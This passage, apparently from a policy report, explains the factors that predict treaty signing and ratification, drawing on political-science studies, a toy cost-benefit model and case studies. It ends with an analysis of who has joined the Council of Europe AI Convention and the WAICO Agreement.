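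Yonatan Lupu applied the same reasoning to treaties in "Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?" (2016). He treated a state's record of joining treaties like a legislator's voting record and used it to estimate which commitments the state prefers. A vote in the Assembly requires almost nothing from a state, whereas ratification takes effort and creates legal duties. A state's treaty record is therefore better evidence of which legal commitments it will accept, though it is slower to reflect a change of government.

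If alignment drives joining, a forecaster needs to know who sponsored an agreement as well as what it contains. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states unhappy with one set of rules may promote another to undermine it, especially where powerful states disagree about who should gain. Their main example is the long dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified foods. Under those conditions, a government may join one agreement partly to weaken another, and how demanding an agreement is will be a poor guide to which states join it. The AI Convention and the WAICO Agreement have very different sponsors, so their membership lists are a good test of whether alignment drives joining.

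The effect of alignment is easy to confuse with the effect of depth. States that vote alike often have similar laws, so a treaty that one of them sponsors will require little change from the others. To separate the two effects, a forecaster needs agreements with similar content but different sponsors. The AI summit declarations, each with a different host, come fairly close.

Spilker and Koubi's data give a rough estimate of how much states imitate each other in ratifying treaties. A state's odds of ratifying a treaty in a given year were about a third higher when the share of its region that had ratified was ten percentage points higher, and about a fifth higher when ten more countries worldwide had ratified. Ratifications by countries at a similar income level made no clear difference.

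These effects are large compared with the 24% for hard treaties, but part of them may not be imitation. Early members do show their neighbours what compliance costs, and few governments like to be the last in their region to join. But neighbours also have similar economies and belong to the same regional organisations, so they might have ratified at about the same time without influencing one another. Either way, a state's forecast probability of ratifying should rise as its neighbours ratify.

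### The capacity to take part

Some governments that favour an agreement don't join it because their officials lack the time. Someone has to read the text, compare it with domestic law, consult other ministries and perhaps draft a bill. Large foreign ministries have lawyers who do this routinely, but in a small one the person responsible for AI may also be responsible for telecommunications and half a dozen UN committees.

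If this explanation is right, the missing states will be small or poor, whatever their politics, and will not have refused to join. They should be more likely to join when their delegates can approve the text on the spot or when they are offered help.

Both environmental studies offer some evidence for this. Spilker and Koubi found that countries with ten times the income per head had about 35% higher odds of ratifying, as did countries with economies ten times the size. Income is an imprecise measure of capacity, since people in richer countries may also care more about the environment. Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance had a larger effect among the poorest tenth and the poorest quarter of countries. This may be because poor governments need help to carry out a treaty, or simply because they join to get the money. WAICO may help distinguish between these explanations, because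 its listed tasks include training and technology exchange.

Capacity also affects which governments take part in drafting an agreement. Elsig and Milewicz argue that taking part in negotiations gives diplomats an incentive to support the result, which makes their governments more likely to sign. A list of the states that took part is therefore useful to a forecaster. Governments that already intend to sign are also more likely to send a delegation, so participants would sign more often even if taking part changed nobody's mind.

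### A simple model of the decision

These explanations fit into a single inequality. The model is a teaching device with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated it from data. A state joins if

**b + r > q × a + s**

where:

- **b** is the gain from other states' cooperation that the state would lose by staying out;
- **r** is any reward for joining, such as money, training or the goodwill of an ally;
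- **a** is the adjustment cost, meaning what it would cost the state to comply in full;
- **q** is the chance that other states, courts or the public will hold it to the rule;
- **s** is the sovereignty cost.

Only cooperation that depends on the state's own membership counts towards b. If other countries will cut pollution anyway, a state that stays out still gets cleaner air, so its b is close to zero. Spilker and Koubi cite the economist Scott Barrett's 1994 result that an environmental agreement among more than three countries is unstable for this reason. Many real treaties are far larger, partly because negotiators find ways to raise b or r. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members and has a fund to help poorer members comply.

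Suppose three states are considering the same set of AI rules. Alta already has strict AI laws. Borea has a large AI industry and few rules. Cela has almost no AI industry and wants training and equipment. Each state considers two versions of the rules, a treaty that comes with assistance for countries like Cela and a declaration. Each state's adjustment cost is the same for both versions. The treaty has a higher q and s. It also has a higher b, because other states take it more seriously.

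| State | Text | b | r | q | a | s | b + r | q × a + s | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alta | Treaty | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Alta | Declaration | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Borea | Treaty | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 12 | No |
| Borea | Declaration | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Cela | Treaty | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3.4 | Yes |
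| Cela | Declaration | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | No |

Alta joins both the treaty and the declaration, while Borea endorses the declaration but refuses the treaty. Cela joins only the treaty, because it comes with help and the declaration offers almost nothing. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to assume that any state willing to join a treaty would also endorse a declaration.

Changing one number at a time shows which explanation matters for which state. Borea's main objection is to the depth of the treaty, though its diplomats might well defend their refusal on grounds of sovereignty. Even with no sovereignty cost, Borea would face a cost of 8 against a gain of 6. To join at the original sovereignty cost, it would need an adjustment cost below 2.5 instead of 10. Cela joins only if the assistance is worth more than 2.4. Borea's support for the declaration is fragile, because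 it would stay out if campaigners or allies could raise the chance of holding Borea to the text from 0.2 to more than 0.25.

Alignment can affect r, which is negative if an ally would punish the state for joining. It can also affect s, since a government gives up more if a rival's officials will interpret the rules. Imitation changes b and r as more states join, and low capacity raises a. The model leaves out governments that never consider whether to join.

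Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so a forecaster can try a range of them. If Borea's adjustment cost were equally likely to be anything from 6 to 14, Borea would endorse the declaration 81% of the time and never join the treaty.

### When negotiators soften a text to win members

Every estimate of how an agreement's terms affect its membership faces a serious objection. Governments soften texts to win over particular states, so they choose an agreement's form and its membership together. Suppose the negotiators in the example relax the rules until complying would cost Borea only 2. The treaty now costs Borea 5.6 against a gain of 6, so it joins. The softer text brought Borea in, but the negotiators softened it only because they wanted Borea to join.

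The effect of strict rules on ratification can be hard to see because negotiators may write a vague text when they expect few states to accept a strict one. Suppose 100 states could join a treaty on each of two subjects. Compliance is easy on the first, so negotiators write strict rules and 90 states ratify. Compliance is hard on the second, and only 30 states would ratify strict rules, so negotiators write a vague text and get 90 ratifications. A researcher comparing the two treaties would conclude that strictness makes no difference, although strict rules on the second subject would have meant 60 fewer members.

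Bernauer and colleagues offer two replies. First, the number of ratifications per treaty ranges from 1 to 180, which would not happen if negotiators had already adjusted every treaty to suit nearly everyone. Second, if powerful states had simply obtained the terms they wanted, those terms should affect strong and weak states differently. The researchers tested this by repeating the analysis on ten subsets of countries, divided by population, income and type of government, and their main findings held.

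Neither reply settles the matter. The variation in ratifications shows that negotiators often misjudge what states will accept, or don't try to please them all, but they could still be adjusting many texts to suit states. The subsets show that different groups respond in similar ways, but a bias that affected all the groups equally would produce the same result.

The researchers concede that they can't remove the problem. The standard remedy would require a separate factor for each of eight design features, one that influences the feature but has no other connection with the treaty's membership. They say the true deterrent effect of specific targets is probably larger than 30%, because negotiators avoid targets when they expect resistance. Their estimates for assistance are probably too high, because negotiators offer it when they need many developing countries to join. The hardest problems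 may never produce a treaty, in which case they are missing from the data.

Other researchers have tried to explain why institutions are designed as they are. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) sought to link the features of international institutions to the cooperation problems states were trying to solve. Koremenos (2011) extended this to missing features. States may leave out a dispute clause because they don't need one or because very precise wording serves the same purpose, but they may also deliberately leave out a clause that would have been useful. Treaties with and without such a clause may therefore address quite different problems, so simply comparing their membership is unreliable.

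Treaties with an optional commitment allow a cleaner comparison, because the subject and the eligible states are the same and only the extra obligation differs. Under the UN Convention against Torture, each party can choose whether to let the treaty's committee hear complaints from individuals, and fewer than half have agreed. This is good evidence that outside supervision deters some governments, at least on human rights.

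The objection matters less for forecasting once the text is finished, because the forecaster then needs only the usual association between this kind of text and the states that join it to hold, whatever its cause. That association can fail when sponsors stop trying to accommodate every state. In 2017, for example, supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons completed it without any nuclear-armed state taking part.

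While governments are still negotiating an agreement, forecasters have to estimate its final terms as well as which states will join. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the text will be soft and a 30% chance that it will be strict. If a state has a 60% chance of joining a soft text and a 5% chance of joining a strict one, its overall chance of joining is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 44%.

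## Why states sign treaties and do not ratify them

A minister can sign a treaty with the cabinet's permission. Ratification also depends on other ministries, on room in a crowded legislative agenda, and on whether the government that signed is still in office. A state's reasons for signing are therefore an unreliable guide to whether it will ratify, so a forecaster has to estimate the likelihood of ratification separately.

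States have left many signed investment treaties unratified. Most of these treaties are agreements between two states to protect each other's investors, and they take effect only when both have ratified. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson 2013) cites a UN inventory from the end of 2005 in which a quarter of the signed treaties, more than 600, had not entered into force. All 15 of Japan's treaties had taken effect, as had 56 of Hungary's 58. More than a third of Russia's 71 had not, and Brazil had signed 14 and ratified none.

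### Where signed treaties get stuck

A signed treaty can stall while ministries prepare it for the legislature, in the legislature, or after the vote, before the government deposits its ratification. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of submitting a treaty in time, the legislature has an 80% chance of approving it once submitted, and the government has a 90% chance of depositing the ratification by the deadline once the treaty is approved. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. The most likely failure in this example is that the government does not submit the treaty in time, which is unlikely to make the news.

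Haftel and Thompson studied 2,595 investment treaties that 176 states signed between 1959 and 2007. They estimated statistically how each characteristic of a pair of states affects the chance that a pending treaty enters into force at a given time. Investment treaties closely resemble one another, so most of the differences in how long they take to enter into force come from the states rather than the texts.

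About 78% of the treaties had entered into force by 2007, and more than 90% of those had done so within five years of signature. A treaty that France and Chad signed in 1960 was still pending 47 years later. The published figures imply that, of the treaties still pending after five years, fewer than two in five had entered into force by 2007. An old signature is therefore much weaker evidence of a coming ratification than a recent one.

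Formal ratification requirements mattered most. Each state received a score from zero to three: zero if the executive needs no legislative approval (Israel), one for a simple majority in one chamber (Greece), two for simple majorities in two chambers (Argentina), and three for a supermajority (the United States). The model used the higher score in each pair of states, since a treaty can't take effect before the slower partner ratifies. It predicts that almost all treaties enter into force within five years when that score is zero, but only about half do when it is two. Broader checks on the executive, such as opposition parties, courts and regional governments, had a much smaller effect.

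Like Spilker and Koubi's environmental study, this study supports lowering the forecast for a state that needs more than an ordinary vote to ratify. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether requiring an ordinary vote affects ratification.

In a federal system, regional governments can object too. Haftel and Thompson mention an investment treaty with Colombia that in Belgium needed the support of both federal chambers and three regional governments. Simmons (2009) argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, a study of six UN treaties, that states and provinces especially resist human rights treaties because they reach into policing, schooling and criminal justice. In 1994, for example, the UN Human Rights Committee found that a Tasmanian law against sex between men violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). Two years later, Australia gave its states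 more say before ratification.

The statistical evidence that federalism slows ratification is less convincing than the evidence from individual cases. In Simmons's estimates, federal states ratified the covenant on economic and social rights a little more slowly than other states, but they ratified the torture convention a little faster. A forecaster does better to check whether a treaty affects powers held by regional governments than to lower the probability of ratification for every federation.

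Courts can also make a government hesitate to ratify. In common law countries such as Australia, judges develop the law through precedent and are quite independent, so it is hard for a government to predict their reading of a treaty or to reverse their decisions. Michael Duffy, then Australia's attorney general, said in 1992 that "it is important that governments assume burdens that are known". Simmons found that common law countries ratified five of the six treaties at a third to half the rate of other countries.

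Haftel and Thompson found the reverse for investment treaties, which entered into force faster when a common law country had signed. The two results are compatible because Simmons included the years before a state signed, while Haftel and Thompson counted only from signature. Common law governments may check treaties before signing, sign less often and then ratify what they sign. If so, a signature from a cautious state is a better predictor of ratification than one from a state that signs readily.

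### Competing for the Senate's time

A treaty can fail in the United States without losing a vote, because the president may never send it to the Senate or the Senate may never hold the two-thirds vote. Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, collected 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and tracked them from 1967. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and the Senate then took about two more years. The United States ratified roughly three quarters of the 352. The longest wait at each stage was more than 40 years.

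Kelley and Pevehouse explain many of the delays by opportunity cost, meaning the value of what else the president and the Senate could do with the time. Treaties rarely win elections, and even a few opponents without the third of the Senate needed to defeat a treaty can threaten to use up days of debate that Senate leaders would rather spend on domestic bills. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, complained in 2009 that the leaders of both parties avoided forcing votes on treaties for this reason.

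If the argument is right, presidents should send fewer treaties to the Senate when their party does well in Congress, because domestic bills can pass then and time is most valuable. Consistent with this, the predicted wait before submission was nearly a quarter longer when the president's party held one standard deviation more of the seats in Congress. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, when little domestic legislation moves, compared with 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in other years. Treaties that needed new domestic legislation took about 40% longer to win consent.

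The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Some of the most striking figures, such as the six-year delay when a treaty requires legislation, are for a human rights treaty under a Republican president, which was already a slow case. Human rights treaties spent an estimated 15 years longer in the Senate than environmental ones. The study also leaves out executive agreements, which presidents conclude without a two-thirds Senate vote. Even so, forecasters should not assume that a landslide election makes American ratification of an AI treaty more likely.

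### When the government changes

A state remains a signatory after the government that signed the treaty leaves office, but the next government may dislike the treaty or have other priorities. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter urging President George W. Bush to send the tobacco control convention to the Senate. Six years into his own presidency, Obama still hadn't sent it. Divided government can also prevent ratification. Bill Clinton signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 but could not get the 67 votes it needed in a Senate controlled by the other party.

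Political change can also lead a state to ratify a treaty it had left unratified. In Simmons's data, countries that had recently become stable democracies ratified the ICCPR at about 2.6 times the rate of countries that had never been democratic. New democratic governments may want treaties that make it harder for a successor to undo their reforms. An election before the forecast's deadline therefore adds uncertainty, and whether it raises or lowers the chance of ratification depends on who is likely to win and what they have said about the treaty.

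### Sincere ratifiers, strategic ratifiers and false negatives

The domestic obstacles described above matter only when a government wants to ratify, so Simmons sorts governments by what they want as well as what they do. Sincere ratifiers value what a treaty requires and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers care little about its contents but ratify because others are doing so, or to win praise, and gamble that nobody will hold them to it. False negatives share the treaty's values but fail to ratify, usually because of domestic obstacles. Simmons's recurring example is the United States, which has long protected women's and children's rights in its own law without ratifying the UN conventions on either.

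Simmons looked for signs of each type in yearly ratification records, covering between 73 and 138 countries depending on the treaty. Democracies ratified sooner, as sincere ratifiers would. Each extra point on a 21-point scale of democracy raised the chance of ratifying the ICCPR in a given year by about 11%. Autocratic leaders tended to ratify most of the treaties later in their time in office, which fits a strategic motive, since the leader gets the praise and a successor faces the demands. The leader may still face the consequences. Chile ratified the torture convention in 1988, under Augusto Pinochet, and British judges relied on it a decade later when they considered whether he could be extradited.

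It is less clear what strategic ratifiers gain. In *Rewards for Ratification*, Nielsen and Simmons checked whether states received more aid, trade, investment or praise after ratifying human rights treaties, and found almost no evidence that they did. Governments may still ratify in the hope of rewards they never receive, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that a sponsor will reward ratification unless it has offered something specific.

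Signing is an easier way to send the same signal. Haftel and Thompson suggest that leaders may sign a multilateral treaty without intending to ratify it if they expect enough others to do likewise, because they get credit for signing and no blame when the treaty fails to enter into force. Signing can also serve a domestic purpose. One motive behind Brazil's unratified investment treaties was to shift the debate at home in favour of foreign investors, which required only a signature.

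The political effort that slows ratification also makes it a sign of a government's commitment. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compared American agreements that went through the Senate as treaties with those that presidents concluded as executive agreements, and found that the treaties lasted longer. Nyarko attributes this to the effort needed to win the Senate's consent, which only a committed government will make.

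International bodies rarely enforce human rights treaties, so the pressure to comply comes mainly from domestic courts, legislatures and campaigners. In *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, Hathaway (2007) predicts that a democracy with a poor human rights record will be less likely to commit than one with a good record, because its own institutions might force it to change. Hathaway expects a poor record to make no difference among autocracies, since nobody at home can enforce the treaty.

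Hathaway tested these predictions on several decades of data from more than 160 countries, for the ICCPR and the UN conventions on torture and on discrimination against women. The data include 1,051 cases of a democracy with reports of torture in a given year, so democracies with something to fear are not rare. Earlier research on compliance also supports the mechanism. It found that full democracies that ratified the torture convention had lower rates of torture than they would otherwise have had, while non-democracies that ratified had higher rates.

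By this reasoning, whether a state ratifies an AI treaty depends partly on how its own agencies already use AI. If the police use face recognition in ways the treaty would restrict, and independent courts could stop them, the interior ministry has good reason to delay ratification. An authoritarian government whose police do the same might ratify sooner, but its ratification would be weaker evidence of how it will behave.

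### Cases from data protection and cybercrime

Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, opened for signature in October 2018 as an amending protocol. At first it could take effect only if every party to the 1981 treaty ratified it. From October 2023, 38 ratifications were enough. By early 2025 more than 40 states had signed and just over 30 had ratified, still too few after six years for it to take effect.

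EU members make up more than half of the Council of Europe, and their delay in ratifying can't have much to do with having to change policy. The GDPR, their data protection regulation, had already applied since May 2018 and is at least as strict as the treaty in most respects. More likely, no minister was in a hurry to ratify because doing so would change little at home. European law also already covers much of what the AI Convention covers. When existing law matches a treaty, states have one less reason to refuse it but may still have no reason to ratify it.

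The UN Convention against Cybercrime shows the opposite pattern, with many quick signatures and few early ratifications. Seventy-two states signed it in Hanoi on the opening day, 25 October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The treaty enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. In a commentary, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime expected that, with so much support, reaching 40 would not take long.

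The register gives a less hopeful picture of the first months, with at least 78 signatures and at least two ratifications. The Dutch government's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* dates Azerbaijan's ratification to 15 April 2026, and its Dutch-language version dates Viet Nam's to 17 April. Tajikistan signed in March 2026, and the Dutch government's change log shows that Albania, India, Kuwait, Norway and San Marino signed on 24 and 25 September, around the time leaders gather in New York for the UN General Assembly.

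The September cluster suggests that the occasion can determine when a state signs. Another cluster is likely before the treaty closes for signature at the end of December 2026, but it will be weak evidence of how soon those states will ratify. Signing doesn't indicate a state's geopolitical alignment either, since Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela signed in Hanoi, as did the United Kingdom, Australia and Sweden.

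The first two ratifiers had unusual reasons to ratify quickly. Viet Nam hosted the signing ceremony, and its capital's name is attached to the treaty. Azerbaijan had evidently studied the text before signing, because it entered reservations to specific articles that same day, including one under which it treats minor offences involving hacking tools as less serious than crimes. A government that has already settled such details has done much of the legal work that delays ratification elsewhere.

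The second additional protocol to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, an older cybercrime treaty, covers sharing electronic evidence across borders. It opened for signature in May 2022. By December 2025, 52 states had signed it and two had ratified it, according to the CADE Project's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Between 30 and 40 countries had meanwhile been reforming their laws along the protocol's lines. Only 54% of states worldwide broadly had specific powers in place to collect electronic evidence. The UN convention also requires such powers, so many of its signatories probably have to legislate before they can ratify.

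The main Budapest Convention opened in 2001. By 2 June 2026, it had 82 parties and only two signatories that had yet to ratify, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A low ratification rate after three years can therefore reflect slow procedures as easily as a lack of will, but it still counts against any forecast with a three-year deadline.

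### Screening and constraint

Governments that already comply with a treaty, or are about to, find it easiest to ratify. A treaty may therefore screen states, attracting those that would have behaved the same way without it, rather than constrain them by changing what they do after they ratify.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. They can't withdraw the acceptance, so it is a binding commitment comparable to ratification. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations after they had accepted the article and in 76% of the observations without acceptance.

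The fifty-point gap does not prove that the commitment works, because many countries lifted their restrictions before they accepted the article. Simmons controlled for measurable differences between countries, such as growth and reserves, and still found that acceptance made a country up to 27% less likely to restrict payments. But von Stein later found that the share of future members restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they accepted. The IMF also encouraged acceptance mainly when a country had already lifted most of its restrictions.

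Some factors that lead countries both to accept the article and to avoid restricting payments, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets, don't appear in any dataset. To allow for them, von Stein estimated three equations together: one for which countries accept the article, one for restrictions among those that have accepted, and one for restrictions among the rest. Countries that accepted more readily than their measured characteristics predicted also tended to restrict payments less than predicted, with a correlation of −0.53.

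This selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the commitment's apparent effect, depending on how long a country had gone without restrictions. Accepting the commitment still made a country 13% less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, but the effect had almost vanished by the second year.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, so evidence of one effect doesn't refute the other. They also objected that von Stein's method depends on strong assumptions about the unmeasured causes, and concluded that selection explains little of the difference between the two sets of results. In a later book, Simmons finds that human rights treaties improve practices on average, mostly in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. The size of the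 effect is still disputed, but neither side defends a simple comparison of members with non-members.

Comparing compliance between states that ratified a treaty and states that did not can badly mislead about the treaty's effect. Suppose 100 states could join an AI treaty, and 40 of them already have laws that satisfy it. Of those 40, 36 ratify. Of the 60 without such laws, 4 ratify and then change nothing. Compliance is then 90% among the 40 states that ratified and 7% among the 60 that did not, even though the treaty has not changed any state's laws.

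Screening, the tendency of states that already comply with a treaty to be the ones that ratify it, is useful to forecasters because a state's existing law and recent reforms help predict whether it will ratify. It can mislead forecasters who treat each new ratification as a sign of the treaty's influence and then raise the probability that reluctant states will follow. Twenty ratifications by states that already complied are little evidence that a twenty-first will ratify if it would have to change its laws. To judge a treaty's influence on a state, a forecaster has to establish what the state was doing several years before it ratified, and whether it changed course for some other reason.

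Counting ratifications can also understate a treaty's influence. The countries that reformed their laws along the lines of the Budapest Convention's second protocol did so when only two states had ratified it. Some may have been preparing to ratify, in which case the protocol was changing laws before it bound anyone. In the IMF case, von Stein considered whether governments had likewise lifted restrictions in preparation for acceptance and thought it unlikely, partly because restrictions gradually returned afterward. A legal change that copies a treaty's wording, or a bill whose stated purpose is to permit ratification, is better evidence of influence than a change that merely preceded ratification.

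### Signs that a signatory is moving toward ratification

The signs below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgement based on the studies and cases above, and nobody has estimated how much weight each sign should get for AI treaties.

| Sign | Where to look | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature has approved the treaty, and only the deposit remains | Official gazette, parliamentary record | The government is waiting for other states or for implementing rules |
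| The government has submitted the treaty for approval | Parliament's list of bills; in the United States, the president's message to the Senate | An election or the end of a session is close, or the treaty has sat in committee for more than a year |
| A bill to bring domestic law into line is moving, or the government has stated that no new law is needed | Explanatory notes, ministry consultations | The bill is stuck, or regional governments say it invades their powers |
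| The state filed detailed reservations or declarations when it signed | The depositary's list | The text is a standard objection that the state attaches to every treaty |
| The state usually ratifies similar treaties that it signs, and does so quickly | The depositary's records for earlier treaties in the same field | The earlier treaties required much less change |
| The government that signed is still in office, or its successor has publicly backed the treaty | Coalition agreements, legislative programmes | Support comes only from the foreign ministry, while the ministry that would apply the treaty is silent |
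| Neighbours with similar laws have begun to ratify | The depositary's list, by date | They already complied, and this state does not |
| The signature is less than five years old | The depositary's list | The state signed at a crowded ceremony and has done nothing visible since |

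## Who joined the two AI treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The AI Convention and the WAICO Agreement have attracted almost entirely different states. By early December 2026, when governments had had 27 months to sign the AI Convention and less than five to sign the WAICO Agreement, Georgia was the only state known to have signed both. Nearly all of WAICO's members had no right to sign the AI Convention, so the difference between the lists reflects the rules on who may sign at least as much as governments' preferences, and does not by itself show that the world has divided into two camps over AI.

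### What the AI Convention requires

Parties to the AI Convention must make sure that public authorities, and private bodies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to challenge a decision based on it, and must have a way to complain to the authorities (Article 14). Parties must seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system (Article 15). They must also adopt measures to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban (Article 16).

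Governments that sign the convention can choose to implement it through legislative, administrative or other measures, as Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* reported when it opened for signature. A state with a good data protection law and an active equality regulator may already comply with much of it.

Article 3 limits the convention's reach. It lets each party choose how to address private companies, a compromise with American negotiators, who had wanted the convention to cover only public authorities. By October 2026 only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had declared their choice. Other signatories can wait until they ratify, so nobody yet knows how far the convention will affect companies in countries such as Britain or Japan.

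Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on AI systems that are not yet available for use. These exemptions cover the uses of AI that military powers most want to keep free of outside rules, so it is less surprising that the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed.

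### Signing rates among the states that could sign

According to the Council of Europe, eleven non-member states helped negotiate the convention. They were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See and five Latin American states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay). Together with the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, that makes 30 states that could sign individually.

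| Group | Could sign | Signed | Rate | Have not signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 79% | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Türkiye |
| Non-members that negotiated the text | 11 | 5 | 45% | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru |
| Both groups | 30 | 20 | 67% | |

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the date of every signature. Nine states and the EU signed on the opening day in September 2024, and eleven more states had signed by mid-June 2026, about one every two months. Albania was the latest, on 15 June, bringing the total to 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026). No one else had signed by 9 November. Only ten eligible states have not signed, and no other states can join until the convention enters into force.

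Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe take-up among the non-members as regionally uneven. Only one of the five Latin American states, Uruguay, has signed, compared with four of the other six. Two more signatures from Latin America would remove most of this difference.

### Why EU members do not appear singly

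No EU member state is on the list, although all 27 belong to the Council of Europe and several, such as France and Germany, took an active interest in the text. This is because, under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU can conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules or alter their scope. The EU's Court of Justice set out the principle in 1971, in a dispute over a treaty on lorry drivers' working hours. Once the EU has legislated on a subject, a member state could undercut the shared law by making its own commitments to non-EU countries.

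The EU's AI Act is a common rule of this kind, and it covers much of what the convention covers. Germany, for example, cannot promise Japan a particular standard of AI oversight if EU law already sets one. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, but the convention doesn't require parties to apply it to national security, which removed one argument for letting member states join separately.

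Forecasters should count the EU's single signature on the Council of Europe convention as covering 27 countries. France and Germany did not sign separately, but this is not evidence of reluctance. If every current signatory ratified, the convention would apply in 47 of the 57 states that negotiated it.

### Two ratifications in 27 months

When the convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped for quick ratifications, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). The EU did not ratify until 15 May 2026, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October.

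Six of the larger signatories had not ratified by 9 November 2026. The table shows what each has to do at home first.

| State | Signed | Main domestic step before ratification |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | The government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and needs no vote in favour |
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Parliament consents, if the treaty is especially important or needs new law |
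| Canada | 11 February 2025 | The government tables the treaty in the House of Commons for 21 sitting days and needs no vote in favour |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | The Diet approves, if the treaty affects legislation, spending or major policy |
| Switzerland | 27 March 2025 | Both chambers approve, and 50,000 voters can then force a referendum if the treaty needs new law |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Parliament passes a ratification law |

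Formal hurdles don't explain this record. The United Kingdom and Canada have the easiest procedures of the six, yet neither has ratified, while Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose divided institutions often block legislation, ratified in less than eleven months. Canada's delay may have more to do with its lack of a general AI statute that it could cite as its way of complying. Its AI bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, a month before it signed the convention.

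Switzerland is the clearest case of slow progress toward ratification. Its government announced in February 2025 that it intended to ratify, and asked its ministries to prepare draft legislation for consultation by the end of 2026. Even if they meet that deadline, parliament is unlikely to vote before 2027, and a referendum could add months. Norway has the advantage that it is adopting the EU's AI Act through the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to three non-members. It has also already declared that it will apply the convention directly to companies.

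A government also loses little by waiting, because an early ratifier gets no vote in a Conference of the Parties and no reports from other parties until there are five ratifications.

### The American signature

The United States signed on the opening day, under President Joe Biden. The Dutch register lists no American ratification or declaration, so the signature still stands, as does the modest duty it carries under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention.

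Nothing in the Trump administration's conduct suggests that the United States will ratify. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the United States did not join the Paris summit statement three weeks later. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve a 40-member scientific panel on the impact of AI, over strong US objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). A government that opposes a panel set up to assess evidence is unlikely to accept a treaty with reporting duties and independent oversight of public authorities.

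The same government endorsed the New Delhi declaration that month, so it does not reject every international text on AI. It seems to prefer non-binding agreements. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, goes further and argues that international agreements cannot bind a federal government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic imperative. That may be too strong as a general rule, since another president could take a different view. But for any deadline before January 2029, a forecaster should start from a very low probability of American ratification. A president could try to avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate by joining through an executive agreement, but would still have to want to join.

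### What the WAICO Agreement sets up

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, and the founding agreement was ready for signature less than a year later. The Council of Europe took about five years to go from preparatory work to a treaty open for signature. WAICO was faster partly because its agreement appears to require much less.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation aims to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". According to SESEC, the organisation's principles include respect for national sovereignty. Its first priority is building AI skills and access in developing countries, and it is also meant to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers. Since its listed tasks set no rules for members to follow at home, the main duties are probably the usual ones in founding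 treaties, such as paying contributions and granting the organisation some legal immunities. These duties are light compared with changing how the police may use software.

The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the harmonisation of technical standards among WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Joining will become more burdensome if WAICO's Council adopts standards and members come under pressure to use them. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will be genuinely plural or a channel for Chinese-led standards.

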